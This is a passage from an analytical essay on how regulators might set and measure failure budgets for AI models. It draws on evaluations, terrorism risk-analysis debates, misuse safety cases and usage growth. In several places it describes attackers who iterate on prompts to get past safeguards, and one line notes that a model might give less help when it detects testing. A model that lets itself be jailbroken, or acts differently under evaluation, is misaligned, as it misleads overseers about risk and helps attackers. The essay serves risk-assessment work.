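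Harm can also build up from answers that each look harmless. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) study conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, with value judgements that aren't their own, or acting against their own values. They argue that a single instance may not matter much, but that repeated ones compound, and people may not realise it. Some users had the model write their romantic messages word for word over 50 to 100 exchanges, and it would be hard to say which of those messages was the failure.

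Refusing to answer isn't a safe default either. Someone who asks what to do after swallowing bleach is worse off with a refusal. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report in which the safeguards failed by not acting. But a needless alert could also hurt a teenager who had confided in the chatbot because of problems at home. A list of failures would have to include both missed and needless alerts, and developers who reduce one will often increase the other.

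### How far the definition moves the number

Broadwater's tests using Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing (APST), a repeated-sampling method, show how much the failure rate depends on the definition of failure. For the main comparison, Broadwater took 90 prompts, five from each of 18 categories of risk, and put each one to every model 100 times with the randomness setting at zero, producing 9,000 answers per model. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers into categories, and Broadwater calculated failure rates under three definitions, each of which includes the one before it.

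| Definition | What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Harmful content | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| Medium | Also answers to harmful requests without an explicit refusal | 19.5% | 1.7% |
| Broad | Also gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% |

Gemma's failure rate nearly quadruples between the strict and medium definitions, while GPT-OSS's is about six times as high under the broad definition as under the strict one. GPT-OSS does better on all three, but its advantage ranges from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 11. With a limit of 5%, GPT-OSS would pass under two of the definitions and fail under the third. (The 5.5% that Broadwater first measured for Gemma came from a different set of prompts, and it counted everything in the broad definition.)

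Strict and medium differ in how they treat the disputed category. The judge was told to put an answer there if it never explicitly refused a harmful request, even if it gave no harmful instructions and suggested a harmless alternative. About 14% of Gemma's answers fell into this category, and many readers might call some of them good answers. OpenAI wants ChatGPT to refuse the unsafe parts of a request and respond cautiously where it can do so safely, so some replies that OpenAI wants could count as failures under Broadwater's rule. Broadwater checked 100 labels by hand and recommends a further check on this boundary, because the failure rates are especially sensitive to it.

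Factual mistakes pose a similar problem because they vary in severity. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) wrote a severity scale for wrong answers and applied it to 21 models with published weights, using 10,000 questions in eight fields, including law, biology and finance. Two AI judges, drawn from a pool that excluded the model under test, scored each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (largely invented) in half points. A third judge stepped in when their scores differed by more than a point.

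Wang calls a score of 3 or more "catastrophic", but the score measures how wrong an answer is, not whether it causes deaths or damage. An answer scores 3 if its central claim is false, as when it gives the wrong law in reply to a legal question, and an invented court case might score 4. A made-up book title in reply to a casual question would therefore count as catastrophic, while a small error in a drug dose might not. In aviation, by contrast, the severity class depends on what happens to the people on board.

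The rate of catastrophic answers ranged from about 3,000 to 63,000 per million, depending on the model. The choice of cut-off affects the failure rate far more than the choice of model. GPT-OSS 20B, which Broadwater also tested, made some error in 586,000 answers per million. About 78,000 scored 2 or more, 5,800 scored 3 or more, and 250 got the top score of 4. Depending on the cut-off, a tester could therefore report failure rates for this model that differ by a factor of more than 2,000 on the same questions.

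These figures need several corrections before anyone could use them in a budget. Wang had an AI write the questions and included traps meant to draw out made-up answers, so the questions are much harder than those in ordinary use. The rates come from a subset of 4,000 questions, although the caption of Wang's table gives 10,000, and GPT-OSS's rate of 250 per million is one answer out of those 4,000. Small models had the two highest rates, but the second judge often returned no score for some models of that size, so part of the difference between models may come from the judging.

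The AI judges were also too harsh. In a pilot with 100 answers and one human expert, they caught every answer the expert considered catastrophic but flagged about 4.5 times as many in total. Dividing by that ratio would put the true range nearer 700 to 14,000 per million. This correction is very uncertain, because the published percentages imply that the expert rated only two of the 100 answers catastrophic and the judges rated nine. In a larger study, three people each scored 519 answers, and humans and AI judges ranked the models in much the same order. The judges' scores therefore seem better suited to comparing models than to estimating how many bad answers a model will give.

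### Sensitive conversations

Companies have published some rates from real use. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often users show signs of a mental health crisis or of unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. The last column applies the paper's estimated shares to a trillion messages a year.

| Signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Messages a year |
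|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 100 million |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% | 500 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 0.03% | 300 million |

The definition differs even within one row. For suicide, OpenAI counted users only if they showed explicit signs of planning or intent, but for messages it counted implicit signs as well. It warns that the estimates may change materially as it revises its definitions. The estimates also depend on the detector's accuracy. OpenAI compares detecting these messages to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. If 100 messages in a million show signs of psychosis and a detector wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest, about ten out of 11 flagged messages will be false alarms.

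A conversation like this is not in itself a failure. People had such crises before chatbots existed, and a good reply may help. Engineers would call it a demand, an occasion on which a safety function has to work, and the failure would be a bad reply. The allowance can then be spread over the demands alone, as with the queries about dangerous biology. Suppose society tolerated 50 cases of serious harm a year from bad replies to messages with suicidal signs, and one bad reply in 10,000 led to such harm. Over all trillion queries the budget would be 5 × 10^-7 per query. Over the 500 million messages that matter, it would be

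50 ÷ (5 × 10^8 × 10^-4) = 10^-3,

or one bad reply per 1,000 demands. Testers could measure that rate with some tens of thousands of replies.

Developers would have to agree on which replies were bad. OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists to rate more than 1,800 replies, and they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. In hard cases like these, where two experts differ on about one reply in four, a limit of one bad reply in 1,000 means little. Developers could count only the replies that every expert rates as bad, which would give a clearer but lower failure count.

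OpenAI says an update to GPT-5 cut replies that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80% in real traffic, but it doesn't give the rate before or after. In tests on difficult conversations about suicide, the new model met the standards 91% of the time, up from 77%. OpenAI chose those conversations because models tend to fail on them, so the 9% failure rate can't be applied to ordinary messages. OpenAI also wrote the standards, and a company that defines its own failures can lower its failure rate by changing the definition. That is a good reason for someone else to approve the list of failures.

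### Outputs and harms

A reply's rating also doesn't establish whether anyone was harmed. Sharma and colleagues tried to measure both potential and actual harm in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025, using Claude models to screen and rate the conversations. They found severe potential to distort a user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion, in 0.076% of conversations. They found signs that a distortion had taken hold, such as a user acting on a false belief, in 0.048%, and signs that users had acted against their own values, such as regret over a message the AI had drafted, in 0.018%.

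The ratio of 0.048 to 0.076, about 60%, can't be used as a harm conversion factor, because the search for actual harm also covered conversations with only moderate potential for harm. The true factor could be lower because the search covered more conversations, or higher because users who regret what they did may never return to say so. Sharma and colleagues regard their figures for actual harm as a lower bound because of this possible underreporting.

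The ratings are rough too. Over 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a rating of "moderate" could easily have been "severe". Users' own judgements wouldn't solve this problem, because in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more approval than average. A company that counted complaints would record many of these conversations as successes.

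### Ways to narrow the definition

Given these difficulties, a regulator could budget only for a few severe, well-defined outcomes. *RADE* comes close to this by capping severe harms. The approach suits the worst risks, because people will agree on whether an attack killed more than 50 people even if they disagree about a chatbot's tone. It also keeps trivial errors from using up the budget.

But the outcome is easier to define than the output that leads to it. A complete weapon recipe is clearly a failure, but an answer that gives a skilled chemist one missing step may be nearly as dangerous, even though it would be useless to most people. Testers would need experts to decide which answers count as failures, and the experts might disagree as often as OpenAI's clinicians did. The list could also omit a severe outcome that nobody has imagined. A regulator might reserve part of the total for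 such outcomes, but would have no good way to choose how much. A short list would also exclude most everyday harm, including the distorted beliefs that Sharma and colleagues found, which would affect about 48,000 conversations a day on a service that handles 100 million a day.

Defining failure for each application would restore much of what makes Pai's method work. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (Garcia-Lorite and Merino, 2026) proposes running one task many times under fixed conditions and grouping the answers by meaning. The organisation decides which outcomes are undesirable and adds up their probabilities. If it can put a cost on each outcome, it can also calculate the expected loss by multiplying each probability by its cost and adding the results. Suppose a loan-screening model wrongly approves 1% of applicants at a cost of $10,000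 each, and needlessly sends 2% to a human at a cost of $50 each. The expected loss is $101 per applicant, $100 of it from wrong approvals.

Engineers can also assess the hazards of a single application. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) does this for tools that use a language model to help write safety analyses. It applies Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, an established method for finding hazards in how the parts of a system control one another, even when each part works as designed. The parts here include the model, the software that checks its output and the engineer on call. The hazards include a report that goes out with unresolved errors, and two documents wrongly attributed to different versions of the model. Each hazard leads to a design rule. These failures are specific enough to count, and a list for a general-purpose model would probably have omitted them.

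Separate definitions also account for how much risk varies by type of use. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for distortion in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software, which made up around 40% of use. A single standard based on the average would be too lenient for one type and too strict for the other.

This definition is weak because the most widely used applications are themselves general. ChatGPT users can move from editing a letter to asking about a medical symptom without saying so, so its developer would have to sort conversations into applications and would make mistakes. Even a narrow task allows too many phrasings to test them all, as Garcia-Lorite and Merino acknowledge. They also point out that the latest US guidance on model risk at banks, issued in 2026, excludes generative AI because it is new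 and changing quickly. And if thousands of companies build on one model, each may meet its own budget while nobody adds up the total risk.

A regulator could instead count harm in the world and not outputs. The tolerated total is already a number of deaths or injuries, so this would remove the need for a harm conversion factor, and it would include harm from refusals and from slow effects. But it is hard to decide which harms the AI caused. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who died after confiding her suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. A count of deaths linked to chatbots would include hers. To attribute it to the chatbot, an investigator would have to judge whether different replies would have changed the outcome, or whether she would have told a person without the chatbot. A count of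 bad replies could miss her death if each reply was sensible by itself.

For common harms, researchers could compare rates between similar groups of people who do and don't use a chatbot, instead of judging each case. That takes years of data and careful matching, since people who turn to a chatbot when distressed differ from those who don't. For catastrophes, limits on outputs have to come first, because counting the harm afterward is too late. Researchers can also use measured harm to check the output limits. If a model met its limit on every listed failure but the measured harm was far above N × p × c, either the conversion factor was too low or the list left something out, which testing against the same list could not have revealed.

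## Users who try to cause failures

A failure rate predicts failures in use only if the mix of inputs stays the same. Fog can hide a no-entry sign from the camera in Pai's aircraft system, but when and where fog occurs doesn't depend on the network's weaknesses. Some chatbot users deliberately look for inputs that cause failures. They send a request repeatedly, change it according to the answers they get, and share whatever works.

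### What an average rate leaves out

Suppose tests on ordinary traffic show that a model gives dangerous help once in a million queries, and one user then finds an input that gets such help half the time. In 20 tries, that user has a 99.9999% chance of at least one dangerous answer. The measured rate could still be accurate for ordinary traffic. A random sample of ordinary queries would almost never include the input, so a model with this weakness and a model without it could both have a measured rate of one in a million.

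The average failure rate is a poor measure of the risk even after people start using the input. If 1,000 users each send it 1,000 times a year, it adds 500,000 failures to the million that a trillion ordinary queries produce, and the overall rate rises only from 1 to 1.5 per million. The harm could rise far more, because people who wanted a dangerous answer are more likely to act on it than people who got one by accident. If one in 1,000 deliberate failures and one in a million accidental failures led to harm, the deliberate failures would cause 500 harmful events a year and the accidental ones would cause one.

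The earlier formula still applies when a user sends the same request n times and the answers vary at random, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For an even chance of causing a failure, the user needs about 693,000 tries if p is 10^-6, but only 69 if p is 1%. A developer can keep n low by limiting how often an account may try.

The formula fails when users learn from each attempt, because p then changes from one try to the next. Suppose the chance of success starts at 10^-6 and doubles every ten attempts. The user then has a 50% chance of having succeeded after about 160 attempts, compared with 693,000 if p stayed constant. The formula that Jones and colleagues use gives every query its own probability, so it would still work if we knew those probabilities. But they depend on the user's skill, what other users have published and what the developer has fixed, none of which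 we can learn from ordinary traffic. Statistical guarantees that rely on random test samples exclude attackers for the same reason.

Once someone publishes an input that causes a failure, others can use it without searching for their own, so p rises. If the developer blocks that input, p falls until someone finds another. A failure rate measured under attack can therefore be out of date within days.

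### How aviation handles attackers

Aviation's one-in-a-billion limit excludes sabotage, which is covered by separate rules. Airports screen passengers and bags. An American design rule, section 25.795, requires cockpit doors to withstand small-arms fire and specified levels of impact and pulling force on the handle. Under an industry standard called DO-326A, manufacturers work through scenarios for electronic attacks on aircraft systems and match the protection to the possible effects. None of these measures sets a maximum probability of hijacking per flight hour.

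*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares the nuclear, aviation, cybersecurity, financial and submarine sectors. All five combine firm guarantees against events they consider unacceptable with probability estimates for other risks.

AI companies can copy passenger screening fairly directly, by checking who their customers are and refusing some of them. The cockpit door is harder to copy, because engineers can test a door against a specified force, but nobody can list the inputs that a chatbot must withstand. Touzet and colleagues doubt that developers can give strong guarantees for current models, because developers don't understand the internal workings of the systems they train. They recommend research into models that developers can prove are safe.

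### The dispute over terrorism risk

Risk analysts argued about intelligent attackers long before chatbots. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) came to rely on the formula

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence,

where threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds, and consequence is the harm it does. The formula has the same shape as N × p × c.

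Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objected that the three terms are often correlated, that the resulting risks do not add up properly and that the inputs are subjective. He also argued against assigning probabilities directly to the actions of intelligent opponents. He recommended that the defender instead predict the attacker's best response to each possible defence and choose a defence accordingly.

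Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defended the formula in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. They considered expected consequences a useful first indicator of risk. They also saw no fundamental difference between estimating probabilities for terrorism and for machines, since both depend on what the analyst knows at the time.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, answered with counterexamples. In one, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who learns the ranking picks the third, because the defender has probably prepared for the top two and the bottom two look unlikely to succeed. The attacks ranked most likely therefore never happen, whatever order the experts choose. Earthquakes, by contrast, do not respond to forecasts. An AI developer that published a list of ten tested failure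 conditions might similarly lead attackers to try conditions that are not on the list.

Keeping the estimates secret doesn't remove the problem. In another example, an attacker can choose plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, cutting its death toll to 100,000, or partly against both, cutting each death toll to 200,000. The attacker should choose B on these figures, so the defender should protect heavily against B.

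Now suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, and the attacker then uses it. Otherwise the attacker tries A, which succeeds 30% of the time. The expected deaths under each defence are

heavy protection against B: 0.6 × 100,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 1,000,000 = 180,000

partial protection against both: (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3) × 200,000 = 144,000.

Spreading the protection is now better, although the defender's probabilities haven't changed. Without that research, protecting heavily against B would have been the right choice, with 60,000 expected deaths instead of 120,000.

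Past success rates can mislead too. Brown and Cox imagine records in which attacks of type A succeeded 46% of the time and attacks of type B only 11%. But elite attackers had made nearly all the type A attacks, and ordinary attackers nearly all the type B attacks. Within each group, B succeeded about twice as often as A. A defender who strengthened protection against A would push elite attackers towards B, which works better for them. An AI company could make the same mistake by judging an ability low-risk because few of the attempts to misuse it in the company's logs succeeded, when only amateurs have tried so far.

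In a letter, Ezell replied that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that nobody had shown that methods from toy examples would work at full scale. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, responded that analysts cannot account for knowledge they don't have, and that a single counterexample disproves a general claim. They are right about the general claim, but their examples don't show how often the formula misleads in practice. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) took a middle position. It called the framework "philosophically suitable" for breaking risk into parts, but expressed risk as a function of the three terms, not as their product. It also warned that the pitfalls of risk analysis tools are sometimes minor and sometimes serious enough to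 invalidate the results.

### Counting attackers instead of queries

If a small number of people cause most of the risk, a developer can calculate risk from the number of attackers and the effort they make. Computer scientists had this idea in the 1990s. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards operational measures of computer security*, wanted to measure how long a system would stay free of breaches under stated conditions, including attack, much as engineers measure reliability. They called their work tentative. *A Quantitative Approach to Computer Security from a Dependability Perspective* discusses the suggestion that such measures could use attackers' effort, including their skill, resources and hours spent, instead of time.

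Budgeting per attempt to cause harm, instead of per query, gives a different figure. The earlier worked example allowed one failure condition to cause 10^-4 events a year. If 100 people a year seriously tried to cause such an event with the model's help, the allowance would be 10^-6 events per attempt. Ordinary traffic could grow tenfold without changing that figure. This budget is hard to set because companies know how many queries they receive but not how many serious attackers they have.

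### Expected harm and release conditions

The fullest attempt to apply this approach to several AI companies at once comes from Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. Companies describe their capability thresholds in different words, so outsiders can't easily compare them. Anterola and colleagues translate the thresholds for misuse into a common unit, the expected harm per year. For each kind of attack,

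expected harm = N × P × h,

where N is now the number of attempts a year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm per success. They count only the harm that AI adds to the existing total.

For cyberattacks, they start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this among ten kinds of attack. Ransomware against large companies, for instance, gets 50,000 attempts a year, a 50% success rate and $4 million per success, or $100 billion. They then assume that AI adds 10% more attempts and that 60% of the additional ones succeed, which adds

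5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion a year.

The 60% comes from a simulated attack on a corporate network. Anthropic's April 2026 model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed all 32 steps in six of ten runs. Multiplying separate estimates for each phase of such an attack gives only 8.4%, and Anterola and colleagues do not resolve this sevenfold difference. The calculation also assumes that existing attackers do not improve. If they too succeeded 60% of the time, AI would add $32 billion through this kind of attack instead of $12 billion.

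Across all ten kinds, a publicly available model of this ability would add $67.9 billion a year. Nearly three-quarters of that comes from phishing, fraud and other low-skill attacks. A model that never completed the simulated attack would still add about $49.9 billion, so the total depends mostly on the assumption that AI brings 10% to 20% more low-skill attempts.

Anterola and colleagues then multiply the harm by an exposure scalar, which represents how much of the model's ability attackers can use under each release condition. They set it at 1 for a public API, which lets any customer's software query the model.

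| Release condition | Exposure scalar | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights (anyone can download the model) | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public API | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| API with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| API for vetted customers | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Use inside the company only | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

The scalar for vetted customers is 90 times higher for government hackers than for low-skill criminals, because identity checks stop most of the criminals but government hackers can pose as a legitimate business.

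Anterola and colleagues use a limit of $1 billion a year, borrowed from the California and New York laws. That is about 1.5% of $67.9 billion, so safeguards would have to remove more than 98% of the exposure that a public API creates. The laws apply the $1 billion to a single incident, whereas the $67.9 billion is a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this and use the $1 billion only as a rough reference.

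The scalars and the division into ten kinds of attack are their own assumptions, and their estimate leaves out any benefit from AI that helps defenders. If defensive AI prevented 75% of the added harm from low-skill attacks, $30.7 billion would remain. The conclusion that a public API exceeds the limit holds across the whole range of cybercrime cost estimates, but the conclusion about vetted customers is much less certain. Their proposed trigger for extra safeguards doesn't use the dollar figures. It applies as soon as a model can complete the simulated attack with a fixed amount of computing.

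In the model, attackers can respond to AI by making more attempts and succeeding more often, but only by fixed amounts. The ten kinds of attack are treated as separate, so criminals don't switch to another kind when a safeguard blocks the first. The number of added attempts also depends on how many attacks people already make. Anterola and colleagues warn that this assumption could fail if AI agents attacked on their own, because one person could then launch far more attempts than any criminal can now. In that case, computing power would be a better guide to N than the number of criminals.

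### Why there is no biological number

Anterola and colleagues apply the same formula to biological attacks but assign no value to N or h. Analysts can check their estimates for cyberattacks against reported breaches and losses, but sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that N is close to zero, nobody has observed the success rate of a complete attack, and h is hypothetical.

They describe P as the product of the chances of completing each stage of an attack, from planning to release, once the earlier stages have succeeded. Raising the chance for one stage from 50% to 100% therefore only doubles P. Current models help most with stages that need information, and they score near the maximum on tests of these stages. The physical stages remain hard, though automated laboratories may make them easier. The product can also make an attack look harder than it is when attackers have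 several routes through a stage, because the chance of completing that stage is higher than the chance for any single route.

The available measurements cannot fill the gap. In Anthropic's trials, people using Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high on a planning task as people without it. For Opus 4.5 the ratio was 1.97, just below the company's warning level of 2. Testers then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and Anthropic gave no error bars, so these differences may be noise. A model might also have given less help if it detected that it was being tested. No existing test meets all three conditions of being hard enough for current models, accepted by several companies and broad enough to cover a whole attack.

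Declining to give a biological figure was the right decision, because it would have looked as precise as the cyber figures with nothing to test it against. The cyber figures are rough, but later data can correct them.

### From attackers' effort to yearly risk

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for an imaginary AI assistant that could help someone cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The case is meant to show that the safeguards keep the added risk below a set threshold, such as a number of deaths a year.

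The evidence begins with a test of how much work an attack takes. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need. Paid testers, who must be at least as skilled and well equipped as the expected attackers, try to get useful answers, and the developer records how long each request takes. The developer leaves the testers' accounts open during the main test so that they can keep working. It then adds the time an attacker would lose to a ban, which it estimates from a separate test. The resulting curve shows how many hours of work it takes to get a given number of answers.

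The yearly risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage per success, p(t) is the chance of success for someone who invests time t, and f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to invest. The integral is the average chance of success over all attempts. Safeguards change p(t) by making the same progress take longer. If r requests would take r ÷ Q days without safeguards (Q being the requests an attacker makes per day), and getting past the safeguards takes another E(r) days, then

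p_with safeguards(r ÷ Q + E(r)) = p_without safeguards(r ÷ Q).

The table applies this to invented numbers. It assumes that each month of useful work requires another three months of getting past safeguards, so 12 months of effort produce three months of progress. It also assumes that less than a month of progress is useless.

| Time invested | Share of attempts | Success without AI | Success with AI, no safeguards | Success with AI and safeguards |
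|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50% | 0 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 3 months | 40% | 0 | 1% | 0 |
| 12 months | 10% | 0.1% | 10% | 1% |
| Average over all attempts | | 0.01% | 1.45% | 0.1% |

With ten attempts a year and 1,000 deaths per success, the expected toll is one death a year without AI, 145 with an unprotected model and ten with safeguards. The model adds 144 deaths a year without safeguards and nine with them. (The published formula for the case without AI contains the success curve for the unprotected model, evidently by mistake.)

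The method produces a yearly risk that a regulator can compare directly with a tolerated total. It uses the time needed to defeat the safeguards, which testers can observe, instead of a failure rate per query. It still depends on expert guesses for a, D and p(t), and Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

It also assumes that attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, and only spend longer on them. It keeps the number of attempts fixed, so a more helpful model doesn't attract more attackers. It considers only novices with less than $30,000, which excludes organised groups and governments. Brown and Cox's objection applies here too, because an attacker who finds one route well defended may choose another. The safety case therefore needs experts to show that no other route could push the risk over the threshold.

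Clymer and colleagues address shared discoveries by continuing the tests after release. Testers watch for methods that other people publish, and the developer promises to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access within a month if the estimated risk is heading past the threshold. In a simulation, someone releases a method that defeats every safeguard, and the risk crosses the threshold three months later because novices need months to finish an attempt. A one-month response is fast enough in that example, but the three-month delay depends on its settings. If a few answers were enough to cause large-scale harm within days, a month would be too slow, and Clymer and colleagues leave that case unsolved.

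### Open weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of the measures its safety case relies on. It can't close accounts, withdraw access or install updates on other people's computers. Users can remove the safety training and train the model further for their own purposes. In the invented example, expected deaths would rise from ten a year to 145 and stay there, because the developer could no longer respond within a month.

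Anterola and colleagues assume that open weights cause twice as much harm as a public API. This scalar of 2 is as much a guess as the others, and it may be too low, particularly if attackers can run many agents on their own computers. Even with a scalar of 2, open weights would be more than 400 times as harmful as access for vetted customers, by their figures.

The remaining option is to make misuse less damaging or less likely to succeed. Clymer and colleagues suggest hardening critical infrastructure and using AI to find and fix software flaws, which would lower D or p(t) in their formula. Brown and Cox similarly recommended that counterterrorism efforts focus less on guessing where an attack will come and more on systems that keep working or recover quickly. These measures take time, and they also help against other attackers.

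A developer that controls access to its model can discover that its estimate of attackers was wrong and correct it. If the developer releases the weights, the estimate has to hold for as long as copies exist, even if users remove the safeguards and add new abilities.

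## Use that keeps growing

Expected harm is use times the failure rate times the harm conversion factor, so when use grows, either expected harm rises or one of the other two factors must fall. The faulty car in TU Delft's example kills one person a century if the maker sells 1,000 and 100 people a year if it sells 10 million. To hold the larger fleet to one death a century, the maker would have to cut the fault's rate 10,000-fold, to one in a billion per car-year. A regulator who fixed both the original rate and the original total would in effect cap sales at 1,000 cars.

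The only other way to keep both numbers unchanged is to lower the conversion factor, c. Each time use doubled, the people and institutions that contain failures, such as pharmacists who catch wrong doses and banks that stop fraudulent payments, would have to halve the share of failures they let through. They could hardly keep doing that for a product whose use doubles every year.

### Growth in AI use

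ChatGPT had about 400 million weekly users in February 2025, 800 million that October and 900 million in February 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). By early December more than 100 million people were paying for it, as DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* reports. The table compares ChatGPT's growth with other published measures.

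| Measure of use | Earlier figure | Latest figure | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users of ChatGPT | 400 million, February 2025 | 1.2 billion, November 2026 | 3-fold in 21 months |
| Monthly users of Google's Gemini app | 650 million, third quarter of 2025 | Over 1 billion, third quarter of 2026 | 1.5-fold in a year |
| Tokens through Google's APIs | 7 billion a minute, third quarter of 2025 | Nearly 32 billion a minute, third quarter of 2026 | 4.6-fold in a year |
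| Tokens through all Google products | 480 trillion a month, May 2025 | 3.2 quadrillion a month, May 2026 | Nearly 7-fold in a year |
| Weekly users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work | Under 1 million, February 2026 | 5 million, early June 2026 | Over 5-fold in four months |

Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write. The Gemini and API figures come from Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). The monthly token totals come from Google's *I/O 2026* (2026). The Codex figures come from 董's *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

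User counts understate the growth in use because each person also uses AI more. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. Token counts probably overstate the growth, since newer models write long chains of reasoning before they answer and agents reread the same files many times. If a thousand tokens counted as one query, Google's APIs alone would handle about 17 trillion queries a year, compared with one trillion in the earlier examples.

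Agent use is growing faster still. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that the number of active Codex users rose more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. The share of individual users who had given it at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold. The fastest growth came from outside software development, so the mix of tasks is changing too. A failure rate measured on programmers' requests in January may not hold for accountants' and lawyers' requests in June, even if the model is the same.

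Older industries grow slowly enough for their safety records to keep up with use. World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors* reports over 20,000 reactor-years of operation in 70 years, and the world's reactors, a little over 400, add about 2% to that total each year. Airlines log the hours of every aircraft, and if flying grew by 4% a year, it would take 18 years to double. When use doubles every year, each year's use exceeds that of all previous years combined. By May 2026, Google was processing as many tokens in four and a half days as it had in a month a year earlier.

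### Four policies for a growing total

The worked example allowed one failure condition to cause 10^-4 mass-death events a year. With c at one in a million, that gave a failure budget of 10^-10 per query. The next table assumes use doubles every year from that starting point.

| Year | Queries a year | Events a year if the rate stays at 10^-10 | Budget per query if the yearly total stays at 10^-4 | Budget per query under a lifetime allowance of 10^-3 |
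|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^12 | 0.0001 | 10^-10 | 6.1 × 10^-10 |
| 2 | 2 × 10^12 | 0.0002 | 5 × 10^-11 | 7.6 × 10^-11 |
| 5 | 1.6 × 10^13 | 0.0016 | 6.3 × 10^-12 | 1.5 × 10^-12 |
| 10 | 5.1 × 10^14 | 0.051 | 2.0 × 10^-13 | 1.2 × 10^-14 |

Ten years of doubling is a demanding assumption. By the last row, use would reach about 175 queries a day for every person on Earth, which could happen only if agents sent most of them.

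**Holding the rate** is the simplest policy for developers, who never have to improve a model once it has passed, but the public bears more risk as use grows. For a single failure condition, the event would happen in year 10 on average once in 20 years instead of once in 10,000, and the chance of at least one event over the decade would be about 10%. A model with ten such conditions, all at the limit, would by then cause an event about every two years, although the total for all AI was supposed to be one a century.

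Holding the yearly total constant means cutting the per-use budget in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of uses per year. If use doubles every year, the developer has to halve the failure rate every year. Other industries have made improvements of this size, but slowly. The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, cites a 2010 OECD report in which the calculated frequency of a large radioactive release fell 1,600-fold between the first generation of reactors and the designs then under construction. That is ten to eleven halvings in roughly half a century, or about one every five years. AI developers can improve faster while failures are common. For example, one OpenAI update cut substandard replies in sensitive conversations by at least 65%. Nobody knows whether developers could keep halving a rate that is already one in ten billion.

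This policy would also make an unchanged model fail its test as use grows. If use doubles within a year, a model that exactly met its budget in January has twice the permitted failure rate by the following January. A regulator could avoid this by setting the budget for the use it forecasts over the model's whole service life, much as aviation's "not anticipated" test covers the entire life of an aircraft type's fleet. The forecast would have to be accurate. Extrapolating ChatGPT's growth in the year to February 2026 would have predicted about 1.65 billion weekly users by November, over a third more than it had.

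**Capping use** keeps both the rate and the total by limiting N. The most that a developer may serve is

N = T ÷ (p × c).

If the model's true failure rate were 10^-8, a hundred times too high for a trillion queries, the developer could serve only ten billion a year. ChatGPT's users were sending that many every four days in mid-2025. A regulator could apply the cap only to requests that bear on the harm, such as those on dangerous biology.

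Companies already restrict use when they want to. Google at first offered Gemini 4 Carbon, which its chief executive called its strongest frontier model, only to a group of trusted cyber defenders, and OpenAI limits how much each Codex subscriber can use. But most such limits protect computing capacity or revenue, and competition loosens them. 董 reports that Anthropic raised the weekly limits on its coding agent by 50% within hours of OpenAI announcing that it had passed seven million agent users. A voluntary safety cap would face the same pressure, so a regulator would probably have to enforce it.

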